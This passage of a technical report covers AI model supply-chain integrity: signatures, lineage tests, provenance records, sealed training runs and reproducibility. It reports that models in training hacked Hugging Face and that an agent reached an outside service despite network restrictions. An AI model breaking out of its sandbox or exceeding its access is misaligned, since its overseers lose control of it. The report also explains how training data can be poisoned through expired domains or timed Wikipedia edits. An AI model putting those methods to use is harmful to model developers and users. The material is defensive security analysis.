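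The result of 0 out of 198 is therefore due more to poor records than to the task being impossible. GGUF has no field for recording the environment, and Liu and Tsai estimate that at least three of the 198 files would match if the user guessed it correctly. In their one test, the compiler setting that made different machines produce the same output had almost no effect on quality. But a perfect match shows only that the quantiser was honest, and if the original weights were malicious, the copy will be too.

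Models that have been fine-tuned (trained further) or merged (made by combining the weights of several models) are harder to check. Their makers changed the weights on purpose, so the original digest can't verify them. CoSAI addresses this in the second of its maturity steps, in which each maker signs the new model and links it to the signed parent. A user then has to decide whether to trust everyone in the chain. According to *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025), some production models have dozens of contributors, which makes checking a bottleneck.

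### Lineage tests on the weights

If the chain of signatures has broken, the weights can still contain clues about a model's origin. Cisco has released a free tool, the Model Provenance Kit, that looks for them. It first compares two models' configuration files. If those are inconclusive, it compares patterns in the weights, such as the geometric relationships between the numbers that represent words. These patterns differ between training runs but tend to survive fine-tuning. The tool combines five such signals into a score from 0 to 1 and treats two models as related if they score above 0.70.

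Cisco tested it on 55 related pairs and 56 unrelated pairs, and the tool misclassified four of the 111. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* gives the detailed rates:

- Accuracy was 96.4%, the share of all pairs that the tool classified correctly.
- Precision was 98.1%, the share of its "related" verdicts that were right.
- Recall was 94.6%, the share of related pairs that it found.

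These rates suggest three missed relatives and one false match. Cisco attributes all four errors to extreme changes, such as shrinking a 12-layer model to 4 layers. Such changes could explain missed relatives but not a false match. Cisco also chose the sample, which is small, and none of the cases it lists involves someone deliberately disguising a copy.

The tool can expose a model that somebody falsely claims to have trained from scratch. It can't replace a signature, because a backdoored version of Llama is still a close relative of Llama. The test works after fine-tuning because it tolerates changes to the model, so it is poor at detecting small malicious ones.

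### Who signs and who checks

NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in NGC since March 2025, and says NGC was the first major model hub to do so. CoSAI and Kliukovkin use NVIDIA as their example of a publisher that signs its models. There is little evidence about whether other large publishers of open weights do the same.

Hugging Face matters more because it hosts over 2 million models. Gan and Ghodsi note that its model pages can include a checksum for each file if the provider supplies one, but users can't reliably verify the information on those pages. Google (2025) planned to build signing into model hubs' upload process and into training frameworks, so that developers wouldn't need to change their code. The August 2026 finding that whole-bundle signing is rare on open hubs suggests that this hasn't become routine. The signing program still carried an "alpha" label, meaning early-stage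 software, in Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025).

Signature checking lags behind signing. Kliukovkin, a contributor to KServe, wrote in July 2026 that enforcing signature checks on downloads "remains manual". KServe is a widely used system for running models on clusters of servers, and by default it downloads a model from storage and starts it without checking a signature. Red Hat ships a separate tool that checks models in such clusters, but administrators have to specify which models it should check.

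Kliukovkin has proposed building signature checking into KServe, and the project was still reviewing his design when he wrote. In its strict mode, the server does not start if the signature is wrong or missing, or if the checking program crashes. If the server accepted models without signatures, an attacker who controls the storage could avoid the check by deleting the signature. Strict mode does let the same attacker stop the model from starting, which Kliukovkin accepts as the lesser harm.

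### Models available only through an API

Many companies offer their best models only through an API, so customers have no weights to hash. The encrypted connection confirms that they have reached the company's server, but it doesn't prove which model answered, because the model name in the reply is just text that the server sends.

In a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, Sharif proposes signing each answer in a way that ties it to a specific model version. Sharif writes that no production system does this. The signatures would give customers evidence if a company later denied which version it had claimed to use, but a dishonest company could still sign answers from a different model.

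A customer who asks the same set of test questions every week might notice if the company switches to a much weaker model. This is less useful for detecting tampering, because answers vary, companies update their models for ordinary reasons, and a backdoor stays hidden unless one of the questions contains the trigger. For stronger evidence, the company could publish a signed digest of the model it claims to run and let an auditor check the weights on its servers against it. The customer would then have to trust the auditor, and the company could still change the weights after the visit.

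## What would a provenance record of a training run contain?

A provenance record should identify the data, code and machines used to produce a model's weights, whereas a signature on the released model identifies only the signer. SLSA already publishes a format for such records. Google argued in 2023 that AI developers need no special version of this format and can treat training data as a kind of dependency. This works well for a small job, but a run that lasts months, with crashes, changed settings and training text written by other models, needs a chain of records.

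### A record for one small job

Google's proof of concept, SLSA for Models, trained small models on CIFAR10, a standard set of labelled pictures, and generated provenance for them. According to Sigstore, it ran on either GitHub Actions or Google Cloud, ordinary build services which Google suggested for training that doesn't need GPUs or similar chips. The project therefore tested the record format, but not the kind of platform companies use to train large models.

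The format would also fit the earlier example in which training job 212 on cluster B produced file 7c1e…. Suppose that job fine-tuned a chatbot on customer-service conversations. A simplified record would look like this:

```
subject
    model.safetensors      7c1e…
buildDefinition
    buildType              fine-tuning, version 1
    externalParameters
        repository         support-bot
        settings file      train.yaml
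        base model         base-2
        dataset            support-chats
    internalParameters
        machine type       8-GPU node
    resolvedDependencies
        support-bot        4f2d…
        base-2             58cc…
        support-chats      90ab…
        container image    d18e…
runDetails
    builder                cluster B
    invocationId           job 212
    startedOn              2 May, 09:14
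    finishedOn             2 May, 17:40
    byproducts
        training log       a07b…
```

The subject is the file that the run produced. The external parameters are the choices of whoever started the job. SLSA treats them as untrusted, so the platform must record them and the reader must compare them with the expected values. The resolved dependencies are the exact files those choices referred to. Somebody could add conversations to `support-chats` next week without renaming it, but the digest 90ab… will still identify the version that job 212 used.

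SLSA advises keeping the learning rate and similar settings in a file beside the code rather than listing them individually in the provenance record. The code's digest then covers them, so a reader can check one digest instead of each setting.

The builder field stands for cluster B and all the hardware, software and staff that a reader has to trust. The model's Build level depends on this field alone. Readers must accept a record only if they trust its signer to sign for the builder it names. Otherwise, they could accept a record from an engineer who ran the job on a laptop, wrote "cluster B" in the builder field and signed with a personal key.

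The format allows a record to omit dependencies, which matters more for models than for ordinary programs. At Build Level 3, the external parameters must be complete, but the list of dependencies is only "best effort". If the training script itself downloaded a second dataset, the record could omit it and job 212 would still qualify for Level 3. That dataset alone could introduce a backdoor. Google acknowledged in 2023 that SLSA needed more work on describing datasets and pretrained models.

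### A chain of records for a frontier run

Suppose the same company trained the base model 58cc… from scratch over three months. An SLSA record describes a job that takes inputs, runs and produces an output, but large training runs are messier. Chaudhuri and colleagues say training is often a series of ad hoc steps that no central configuration records. Many training libraries also let engineers "sideload" new data or code into a run that has already started.

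The company could split the run into segments and start a new record whenever the job restarts or somebody changes the code, data or settings. In this example, the run crashed at step 46,000, and the engineers resumed from the checkpoint saved at step 40,000 with a lower learning rate.

| Record | Inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Filter | Raw crawl 11a0…, filter code 5c9d… | Clean text 2e47… |
| Generate | Older model 83fb…, prompts 6d02… | Synthetic text c95a… |
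| Mix | Clean text 2e47…, synthetic text c95a…, mixture file 0b8e… | Training set f310… |
| Pretrain 1 | Training set f310…, code and settings 4a6c… | Checkpoint 9d71… (step 40,000) |
| Pretrain 2 | Checkpoint 9d71…, training set f310…, new settings e2b5… | Base model 58cc… |
| Fine-tune (job 212) | Base model 58cc…, conversations 90ab…, code 4f2d… | Released weights 7c1e… |

Each output except the last appears again as an input further down, so a reader can trace the released weights back to the raw crawl.

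C2PA, a coalition best known for tamper-evident labels on photos and videos, recommends the same structure in its *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*. Each checkpoint gets a signed record that lists the previous checkpoint and the dataset as "ingredients", and a fine-tuned model's record lists its base model and fine-tuning data. C2PA also accepts a record for the final model alone if the developer won't release any version from an intermediate checkpoint. That is enough to tell versions apart but not enough for security, because an unreleased checkpoint can still carry a backdoor into the final model if the run resumes from it.

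Chaudhuri and colleagues recommend signing every checkpoint of a long job on shared machines, because an attacker could otherwise interrupt the job and make it reload a corrupted checkpoint. Google left this off by default in its signing library because checkpoints are huge and signing them causes delays. The digest should cover the whole checkpoint, including the run's position in the training data, because C2PA warns that an attacker can poison a model just by changing the order of the examples.

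The origin of synthetic data is easy to record if the company has the weights of the older model that generated it. If the company bought the text through another company's API, it has no digest for that model and can record only the model name and date in the API response, so it can't trace the text's origin any further.

Post-training adds human judgement to the inputs. A rater who deliberately rewards bad answers can change the model, so Chaudhuri and colleagues want provenance to cover the rating process too. After catching such a rater, the company could use the record to identify which models to retrain, though the record wouldn't prevent the sabotage.

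### What a missing link would hide

Suppose the record for Pretrain 2 listed its starting checkpoint as d406… instead of 9d71…, and no record explained where d406… came from. Somebody could have swapped in a copy trained further on poisoned text. All six signatures would still be valid and each record would be true, so a reader who checked the records one at a time would find nothing wrong.

The reader therefore has to check the links between records as well. This short Python function does so, once the reader has verified the signatures:

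```python
def find_gaps(records, approved):
    made = {r["output"] for r in records}
    return [(r["name"], i) for r in records for i in r["inputs"]
            if i not in made and i not in approved]
```

The set `approved` holds the digests of inputs from outside the chain, such as the raw crawl and the reviewed code. In the altered example, the function returns Pretrain 2 and d406….

A gap can have a harmless cause. For example, engineers sometimes rearrange a checkpoint's files to suit a different number of machines, which changes the digest but none of the weights. A reader can't tell this conversion from an attack unless the conversion has its own record. The function also can't detect an input that nobody recorded, such as the second dataset that job 212 might have downloaded.

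### Fixing trillions of tokens in one value

The digest f310… covers the whole training set. If the set contains 15 trillion tokens (the pieces that a tokenizer produces) at 4 bytes each, it takes up 60 terabytes. Hashing it in one stream at 2 gigabytes per second would take more than eight hours, and anyone who wanted to check even a small part of it against the digest would need all 60 terabytes.

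A Merkle tree, the structure that Sentry uses for weights, solves both problems. The developer cuts the dataset into shards, which are files of perhaps 1 gigabyte each, and builds the tree from their digests. The single digest at the top is the root. With only four shards, the tree looks like this, where H is the hash function:

```
                  root = H(A, B)
                 /              \
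        A = H(d1, d2)        B = H(d3, d4)
         /        \           /        \
       d1          d2       d3          d4
        |           |        |           |
     shard 1    shard 2   shard 3    shard 4
```

A training machine that has loaded shard 3 needs only the root, d4 and A to check it. It hashes the shard to get d3, combines d3 with d4 to get B, and combines A with B. If the result equals the root in the signed record, the shard is the right one. The real dataset would have 60,000 shards, and checking one would take 16 digests, or 512 bytes.

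The developer can also build the tree from individual examples, as *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) does for a set of sound recordings. Each leaf combines an example's identifier, its label and the digests of two files, so an attacker who flips a single label changes the root. The training program checks the root before it loads any data and stops if the root is wrong.

Chaudhuri and colleagues leave open how fine-grained the record should be. At 1,000 tokens per document, the dataset above has 15 billion documents. Their digests would fill 480 gigabytes, compared with about 2 megabytes for the shard digests, but the developer could then use about a kilobyte of digests to prove that a particular document was in the dataset.

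Proving that a document was absent is harder. The developer could build a second tree with its leaves sorted by digest and show that the digests just before and after the missing one are adjacent. But a copy of the document with one extra space would have a different digest, so the test would miss it. *Training Witnesses* (2026) describes a method that aims to give evidence that a model did not train on certain data, without relying on the developer's word.

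A run may use only part of its dataset, so a document's presence there doesn't prove that the model trained on it either. *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (2026) presents a system that records how each example is used during training, and tests it on two medical datasets. For a frontier run, recording the sampling code and its random seed would probably add less overhead, and an auditor could use them to reconstruct the order of the examples.

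A hash tree can also commit a developer to hundreds of checkpoints at once. *SciCheck* (2026), a scheme for scientific research, puts all the checkpoints from one pass through the data under a single root. The scientist then keeps only the segments that a checker selects, and so never has to store more than one pass.

This hashing can slow down data handling. *PAL*M* (2026) uses secure hardware to attest to properties of models. In one example from the paper, attesting to a dataset added 38% to 43% to the time. Attesting to training added far less, because the measurement takes little computation compared with the training itself.

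### Atlas and other automatic recorders

If engineers wrote these records by hand, they would forget some inputs and could lie about others. Chaudhuri and colleagues describe three ways to automate the work. Libraries that load data and save checkpoints can log each use, but they miss any program that reads files another way. Storage systems already log every file access, but it is hard to tell afterwards which model each access was for. The ideal is a sandbox that blocks all undeclared inputs, though it works only if the organisation makes everyone run their jobs in it.

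*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) describes a system from Intel Labs that runs a recording program beside each training job. The recorder hashes every file that enters the job and uses a verification service to check that the file has the expected digest and an acceptable history. The job runs in a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor that isolates the job from the rest of the machine and can prove to an outsider what code it is running. When the job ends, the recorder signs a record of the inputs, outputs and environment with a key generated inside that hardware, and sends the record to a transparency log.

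Each Atlas record includes the digests of the files and of the earlier records for its inputs, which makes the chain stronger than the one in the table. Two records might both list checkpoint 9d71… as their output, one of them written later to hide what happened. With Atlas, the next record in the chain identifies which of the two it relied on.

Spoczynski and colleagues tested Atlas by fine-tuning BERT, an older language model, and a BGE reranker, a model that sorts search results. Recording added less than 8% overhead to training in every test, mostly because of the time needed to write the records. The time to check a model grew in proportion to its size, and reusing earlier results cut that time by up to half.

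Spoczynski and colleagues call these figures preliminary and don't break them down by test. The figures are weak evidence about a frontier run, which spreads one job over thousands of GPUs. The prototype relies on Intel's processor hardware, and the researchers leave jobs that span several secure machines to future work. They also say that GPUs still lack full support for attestation. Atlas relies on the honesty of the people who run the log and the verification service, and it doesn't cover physical attacks on the hardware.

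*AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a stricter platform, which trains every model with a fixed workflow and doesn't let developers run their own code, because that code could bypass the recorder or falsify the record. This might suit a company that only fine-tunes standard models, but frontier developers write much of their own training code and would be unlikely to accept it. *AIBoMGen* describes the system as a reference design, not a finished service.

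### A gate that checks the records

A provenance record is useful only if somebody refuses models that lack one. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes an automatic gate that every model, dataset or package must pass before a company trains with it or deploys it. The gate requires two sets of signed claims.

| Training claims | Release claims |
|---|---|
| Datasets, their versions and how the job sampled them | Name, version and digest |
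| Code, settings and commits | File format, with unsafe ones such as pickle ruled out |
| Container image and library versions | Whether the bundle contains custom code |
| Learning rate, batch size and random seeds, as a hash | Results of malware scans |
| Type of chip and driver versions, as a hash | Results of basic tests |
| Start and end times, log digest and output digests | Permissions the model needs to run |

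The gate then allows the artefact, blocks it or quarantines it for a person to examine. Tan and colleagues describe the case of a team that downloads an unsigned checkpoint in a format that can run code when loaded. The gate scans the files, quarantines the checkpoint and reports that the team should convert it to a safe format or obtain a signature.

This design has no results yet. Tan and colleagues plan to test it on three threats: a fake package modelled on the PyTorch attack, a collection of malicious files from Hugging Face, and models with backdoors. Their main measure is the share of attack steps at which at least one rule fires. A gate that quarantined everything unsigned could score well on that measure and still be useless in practice, because few models on open hubs are signed. They also plan to count the harmless files that the gate wrongly stops, which may be more informative.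 They accept that the gate can't reliably detect a subtle backdoor.

### Bills of materials

Many companies already keep a software bill of materials, which lists the components of a program. The two main formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, now have versions for AI that can list datasets and models. CycloneDX is standardized as ECMA-424.

If a training library turns out to have a flaw, a company can search these lists for every model that used it. But the company can't tell from a list alone whether it is accurate. C2PA points out that SPDX 2.3 files have no signature, so an attacker who changes a component can also change its checksum.

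*TAIBOM* (2025) proposes an AI bill of materials with signed attestations, which would expose that kind of edit. A signature still can't show that the list was complete. Chaudhuri and colleagues distinguish a bill of materials, which covers what is in an artefact, from signed provenance, which also covers how it was made. Who compiles the list also matters. A list generated by a platform that monitored the job has a better basis than a form an engineer fills in afterwards, provided the engineer can't tamper with the platform.

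Provenance records and AI bills of materials overlap, and the industry hasn't settled on one. Google's view in 2024 was that SLSA provenance could hold the same supply-chain information as an AI bill of materials, and that the rest belonged in the model's public description. Tan and colleagues use provenance for the training claims and a CycloneDX bill of materials for the release claims.

### The secrecy objection

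Few frontier developers would want to publish the chain in the table. Competitors would learn from it where the text came from, how much of it was synthetic, which model generated the synthetic part, and when the engineers lowered the learning rate.

Replacing these details with digests may not hide them. Anyone with a copy of a public dataset can hash it and look for a match. Tan and colleagues would record the learning rate, batch size and random seeds only as a hash, but a competitor could hash every plausible combination until one matches. The usual remedy is to add a long, secret random number to the data before hashing it.

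The developer can commit to the full record without publishing it. On the day of release, it posts a digest of the record and a random number in a transparency log. An auditor who later receives both can recompute the digest and confirm that the developer hasn't changed the record since. With a hash tree over the separate entries, the developer can reveal some and keep the others private, for instance to show which base model it used but not the data mixture. The public can't check the record itself and has to trust the auditor. A record that was false on the day of release will still match its digest.

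A summary attestation reveals even less. Someone with access to the full record checks it against a policy and signs a short statement, such as "model 7c1e… meets Build Level 2". SLSA recommends a format for this, the Verification Summary Attestation. A user can check one statement instead of hundreds of records, but can't use it to answer questions the policy didn't cover. For example, if researchers discover next year that a popular dataset was poisoned, the summary won't show whether the model trained on it. If the developer signs its own summary, the user also has to take the developer's word that the model meets the policy.

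Cryptographers are working on a third reply. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes protocols that certify statistical properties of a dataset without revealing any examples. A developer could perhaps prove that no more than 5% of its text came from forums. Each proof covers only the property it was designed to certify, and proving the whole training computation takes far more compute. According to *Training Witnesses*, proofs of the whole computation are still limited to tiny models.

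A developer can still keep the full record for its own security team, which has the most use for it after a break-in. But its lawyers may object to creating even an internal record, because a complete list of data sources could become evidence in a copyright lawsuit.

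## Can a training run be sealed off from undeclared inputs?

A developer can come close to sealing a pretraining run, but it can't seal the web crawl that comes before, and it can seal reinforcement learning only by replacing parts of the outside world with copies. Sealing is useful because job 212's provenance record could omit a dataset that the training script downloaded. In a sealed, or hermetic, job, the download fails, so the list of declared inputs is complete.

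The strictest wording comes from the specification's alpha draft, where SLSA's *Requirements* told makers to declare every step, source and dependency up front with an immutable reference, and to run the build without network access. An immutable reference, such as a storage location plus a SHA-256 digest, always points to the same file. The draft's top level also barred people from changing the output through options set when they start the build, so every choice had to be in the build script. The current version lets a build fetch more dependencies while it runs, even at Build Level 3.

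Applying the draft's rule to each stage of training gives very different answers.

| Stage | Can it run sealed? | What may still come from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting data | No | The web pages themselves |
| Filtering | Yes, if every filter runs inside the cluster | Quality scores from a model behind an API |
| Pretraining | Nearly | Packages, remote settings, engineers' interventions |
| Fine-tuning on stored conversations | Nearly | The same as for pretraining |
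| Reinforcement learning | Only with substitutes for live services | Web pages, tool responses, scores and ratings |
| Quantising and packaging | Yes | Usually nothing |

### Pretraining on a frozen corpus

By the time pretraining starts, the developer has collected all the text and can pin it with the root of a hash tree. The developer can also pin the training code, container image and settings by their digests. The GPU driver is part of the host machine, not the container, so the developer can pin it by hashing the disk image from which every host boots.

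The ban on network access needs one exception for traffic within the job, because thousands of GPUs training one model have to exchange results constantly. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, offers this kind of restriction in SageMaker, its service for training models. Training containers there have internet access by default, but AWS's *Run Training and Inference Containers in Internet-Free Mode* (2026) describes a setting that blocks all their outbound calls except those to other containers in the same job. According to AWS's help pages, separate platform processes download the inputs listed in the job definition and pass them to the container. The container receives no AWS credentials, so malware like the LiteLLM attackers' would have none to steal, and it couldn't send anything else it found to an outside server.

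Whoever starts the job chooses this setting, so a careless or malicious engineer can leave it off. The platform therefore has to record the setting in the signed provenance, and the person or program checking the provenance has to reject jobs that ran without it.

### What still leaks in

A job that runs `pip install litellm` when it starts gets whatever version PyPI offers at that moment, and for part of 24 March 2026 that version was malware. The following month, a malicious release of elementary-data, a tool for monitoring machine-learning systems, stayed online for about twelve hours, according to Techzine's *Malicious Python package poses new supply chain threat*. Two identical jobs started a day apart could have run different code. Long training runs are especially exposed, because a job that installs packages when it starts reinstalls them after every crash.

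The developer can prevent this by giving pip the exact version and digest:

```
litellm==1.82.6 --hash=sha256:91c4…
```

Pip then refuses any file with a different digest, but the developer still has to choose a safe version. Version 1.82.6 was the last clean release before the March attack, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *TeamPCP Expands Supply Chain Campaign With LiteLLM PyPI Compromise*. If the developer had chosen 1.82.8 during the attack, the same kind of line would have installed the malware at every restart.

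Ready-made containers also need digests. Markovic (2026), in *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year*, reports that attackers compromised version 1.107.0 on both PyPI and Docker, a system for distributing container images. Fetching the image by its version label would have been no safer than installing the Python package.

A job may also read settings, such as the data mixture, from a server while it runs. The developer can copy these settings into a file at the start and hash the file, but then has to restart the job to change them.

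Interventions after a loss spike are harder to declare because nobody knows in advance that they will be needed. If the loss jumps, the engineers may want to go back and skip the text that seems to have caused it. To keep the seal, they can have a colleague review the new settings and then start a new segment, as after the crash at step 46,000. Each segment is then hermetic, although nobody could have declared the whole run at the beginning.

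They could instead write the response into the training code beforehand, for instance "if the loss rises by half, go back 1,000 steps and skip 200 batches". This keeps the whole run sealed. But an automatic rule may respond badly to a failure they didn't foresee, which could waste days of work on an expensive cluster.

### Web pages that change after indexing

A crawler can't be hermetic because its purpose is to fetch pages whose contents nobody has fixed. The developer can compute a page's digest only after downloading it, and Chaudhuri and colleagues warn that somebody could poison the data before or during the download. A seal can therefore begin no earlier than the stored copy.

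The publisher of an image dataset may distribute only a list of web addresses and captions, because of storage costs, privacy or copyright, and leave each user to download the images. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, showed how an attacker could exploit the delay between the list's publication and the download. Domain names expire when their owners stop paying for them, and an attacker who buys an expired domain from the list can serve different images to everyone who downloads the dataset afterwards.

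For $60 a year, an attacker could have bought enough expired domains to control 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. For $1,000, the text of the paper gives a share of 0.02% to 0.79% across ten datasets, while its table, which adds three newer datasets, gives minimum shares of 0.01% to 0.61%. Older datasets tend to be easier targets because more of their domains have expired, but new ones are vulnerable too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day it came out, 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains that cost less than $1,000 in total.

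Such small shares can be enough. Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total, in a local copy of the data without changing any captions, then trained an image model on it. Their attack made the model put a chosen image in the wrong category 60% of the time. A similar attack made a safety filter treat a chosen image as unsafe more than 90% of the time.

They also bought six domains from each dataset and logged the requests, without serving any images. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They searched two datasets for signs of earlier attacks of this kind and found none.

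The publisher can stop this attack by adding each image's digest to the list, provided the images were clean when the publisher hashed them. The user's download program then discards any image that doesn't match its digest. After the researchers contacted them, the maintainers of six of the datasets added digests, and the most popular download program gained an option to check them. That option matters because two older datasets of faces already had digests, but most of the popular download scripts didn't check them.

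However, digest checks also reject harmless changes. Carlini and colleagues compared the original images from a 2018 dataset, Conceptual Captions 3M, with what the same addresses served in 2023. Of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million had the original digest. Websites may have just resized or re-encoded many of the changed images. Requiring matching digests would have removed two-thirds of the dataset. A looser comparison that tolerates small changes would keep more images, but an attacker could design a poisoned image to pass it.

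A Wikipedia snapshot can be poisoned before anyone computes its digest, and a later digest check would then accept the poisoned text. Wikipedia regularly publishes snapshots of all its articles, and the program that makes them copies the articles in a predictable order. Carlini and colleagues could usually predict when it would reach a given article to within about half an hour. An attacker could edit the article just before then, and the snapshot would keep the edit even if someone corrected the live article minutes later.

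"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" estimates that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles by editing them just before a snapshot. The estimate comes from edit histories, since the researchers didn't alter any articles, and Wikipedia's limits on editing would probably reduce it in practice. The paper suggests holding each snapshot back and applying corrections from trusted editors before releasing it. Extending the wait from five minutes to a day would raise the share of vandalism caught from 50% to 90%. A day's delay seems minor for a pretraining run that lasts months.

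### Why reinforcement learning is the hard case

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Much of the training data therefore doesn't exist until the run produces it.

A coding agent is a model that uses software tools to complete tasks by itself. To fix a bug during training, it might search the web for an error message, read a forum page, install a package and submit a patch. Nobody can list the forum page as an input in advance, because the search terms come from the model and will change as it learns. An attacker who controls the page or the package can influence the attempt, and therefore the weights trained on it.

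The score may also come from outside the training run. If the grader is another company's model behind an API, that company can update the model without changing the model's name, and the same patch may get a different score the next day. Such an update could do more harm than a poisoned web page because it affects every attempt the grader scores. Sample answers or critiques from other companies' models create a similar problem.

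Human ratings don't exist until someone has read the model's answers. The developer can collect the ratings in batches, hash each batch and use them to train a reward model to predict what score a person would give. The sealed training run can then use the reward model. But the reward model learned from ratings of older answers, so it may give high scores to new kinds of answers that people would dislike.

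The AWS setting isn't available for SageMaker's ready-made reinforcement learning container because, according to AWS, the container needs access to Amazon's storage service. The restriction comes from the design of one product, so it is weak evidence about reinforcement learning in general.

OpenAI's experience is better evidence of the work and expense involved. After its models hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the company paused research workloads in which frontier models could run code or use tools that reach the internet. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, it later restored a more limited way to run code and assessed workloads individually before letting them resume. The stricter security rules required substantial engineering work and caused significant costs and delays. Keeping undeclared data out of a hermetic run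 requires much of the same work on the system's boundary, although OpenAI's aim was to stop its models from getting out.

### Copies, recordings and logs

The developer can copy websites into the cluster, hash the copies and let the model browse them. This works fairly well for reference material such as software manuals, but badly for interactive sites, because a copied shop can't take an order and a copied search engine covers only the copied pages. The copies also go out of date, and they preserve any malicious text the sites contained when they were copied.

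Recording responses can cover services that the developer can't copy. This Python function stores the response to each new request, and `fetch` stands for a function that contacts the real service:

```python
from hashlib import sha256

def respond(request, recorded, sealed):
    key = sha256(request).hexdigest()
    if key not in recorded:
        if sealed:
            raise LookupError("no recorded response")
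        recorded[key] = fetch(request)
    return recorded[key]
```

The developer first runs it with `sealed` set to false, then hashes the recordings, declares them as an input and sets `sealed` to true. From then on, the model can receive only recorded responses, but a model in training keeps making new requests, which now fail. It may learn to make only the requests that work, which is poor preparation for the real web. Repeated requests can also return outdated responses. If the model views a shopping basket, adds an item and views the basket again, the function returns the first response and the basket still appears empty. Recording the whole sequence would fix this only as long as the model takes the same steps in the same order.

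A logging proxy sacrifices less realism because the model can still use live services. All traffic passes through one server, which keeps a copy of everything that comes back. If a run made a million attempts and each read 50 pages of 100 kilobytes, the log would take up 5 terabytes, which is manageable compared with a pretraining corpus. The proxy has to decrypt the traffic to record it, so the log may contain passwords and personal data. The proxy also doesn't block anything, so the model may have learned from a malicious page by the time an investigator finds it in the log.

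All of these methods work only if the training run has no other route to the outside. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an agent in a training run had reached an outside service despite network restrictions, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). A developer that declares a seal therefore needs to test it. OpenAI had announced in August that it was investing in automated tests in which models continuously probe its security boundaries with simulated attacks, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

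Sealing the stages separately may be the most practical compromise. The developer splits reinforcement learning into rounds. In each round, the model attempts tasks with live tools on one set of machines, and the platform logs and hashes the attempts. A second set of machines, with no outside access, then updates the weights using only the logged attempts. An attacker who breaks in through a web page can reach the first set of machines but not where the developer stores the new weights. Poisoned attempts can still get through, because the hashes only detect changes made after logging.

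Under this arrangement, the model can still use the real web, but it learns from attempts made by a slightly older version of itself. Shorter rounds reduce that lag but create more files to hash and more records to keep.

### Two possible requirements

A developer could meet this requirement today by blocking outside network access for every pretraining and fine-tuning job, listing all the job's inputs by digest before it starts, and having the platform record both facts in the signed provenance. Engineers who want to intervene during a job would have to end it and declare their changes as inputs to the next one.

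No developer is known to meet a stricter version that includes reinforcement learning. To meet it, a developer would have to fix every tool response, web page, score and rating by digest before the run began, and let outside testers confirm that nothing else could reach the model.

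## Can a training run be repeated to check that nothing was changed?

A sealed run comes with a complete list of its inputs, so an auditor could train the model again from that list and compare the digests of the two sets of weights. If the digests matched, any tampering must have altered both runs in the same way. In practice, two untampered runs from the same inputs usually end with different weights, although engineers have made a lot of progress on this problem since 2025. A second frontier run would also cost about as much as the first, so most proposals re-run only a sample of the training. This detects widespread tampering well but is poor at detecting a single brief change.

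### Why identical runs diverge

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, about seven in the common single-precision format, and round after every addition. The result can therefore depend on the order of the additions. Qiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DASH*, give an example with three numbers:

```
(100,000,000 + 0.000001) − 100,000,000 = 0
(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 0.000001 = 0.000001
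```

In the first line, the computer would need 15 digits to store the sum in brackets, so it rounds the small number away.

A GPU splits each large sum among hundreds of small processors. The fastest method lets each processor add its part to a shared total as soon as it finishes, so the order of the additions depends on small differences in timing. The program `build_a` had the same problem when it joined compressed files in the order they were finished. Qiang and colleagues repeated one training calculation ten times with identical inputs and compared the gradients, the numbers that determine how far each weight moves. The largest difference averaged between 0.0002 and 0.0005, depending on the setup.

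Communication between chips also affects the order of addition. Each GPU computes gradients from its own share of the data, and the GPUs then add their results over the network. If a run crashes and resumes on fewer machines, the sums are divided differently. The same happens when engineers split a large model among a different number of GPUs, a problem that *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) examines. Restarts cause further differences if the checkpoint omits the run's position in the data or the state of its random number generator.

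Different types of GPU, or different versions of a software library, may also divide up the same multiplication differently. Even the number of examples a GPU handles at once can matter, because GPU programs add numbers in whichever order is fastest for that many examples, according to *LLM-42* (2026).

These differences grow during training because each step starts from the weights that the previous one produced. In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) trained ResNet-20, a small image classifier, then repeated the run with the same starting weights, data order and settings. After one step, the gap between the original and the repeat was 0.1% of the gap between two models trained independently from different starting weights. By the end of training, it was about 96%.

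The two models may work equally well, but their digests differ, and an auditor can't tell from the digests whether rounding or an attacker caused the difference.

### Training that repeats exactly

Engineers can remove these differences by fixing the order of every addition. PyTorch's deterministic mode does this where it can and stops with an error where an operation has no ordered version. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), PyTorch guarantees identical results only within one release on one platform. When Jia and colleagues tried the mode in 2021, the repeated ResNet-20 run still ended 57% as far from the original as an independent model did. Training also needed much more computation, and accuracy fell by more than one percentage point. On the larger ResNet-50, the mode didn't reduce the gap.

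Much of the slowdown from making a language model's training repeatable comes from the backward pass of attention. Attention relates each piece of text to the others, and the backward pass computes its gradients. Processors have to wait their turn to keep the additions in order. In FlashAttention-3, a widely used attention program, the ordered version of the backward pass handles up to 37.9% less data per second.

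Qiang and colleagues rearranged the schedule so the processors wait less, which made the ordered version up to 1.28 times as fast. Across complete layers of models such as Llama 3 8B, the average gain was only about 5%. This suggests the operation takes up a modest part of training time, so a deterministic run should lose well under 37.9% of its speed overall. They say the 5% gain matches their internal experience on thousands of GPUs.

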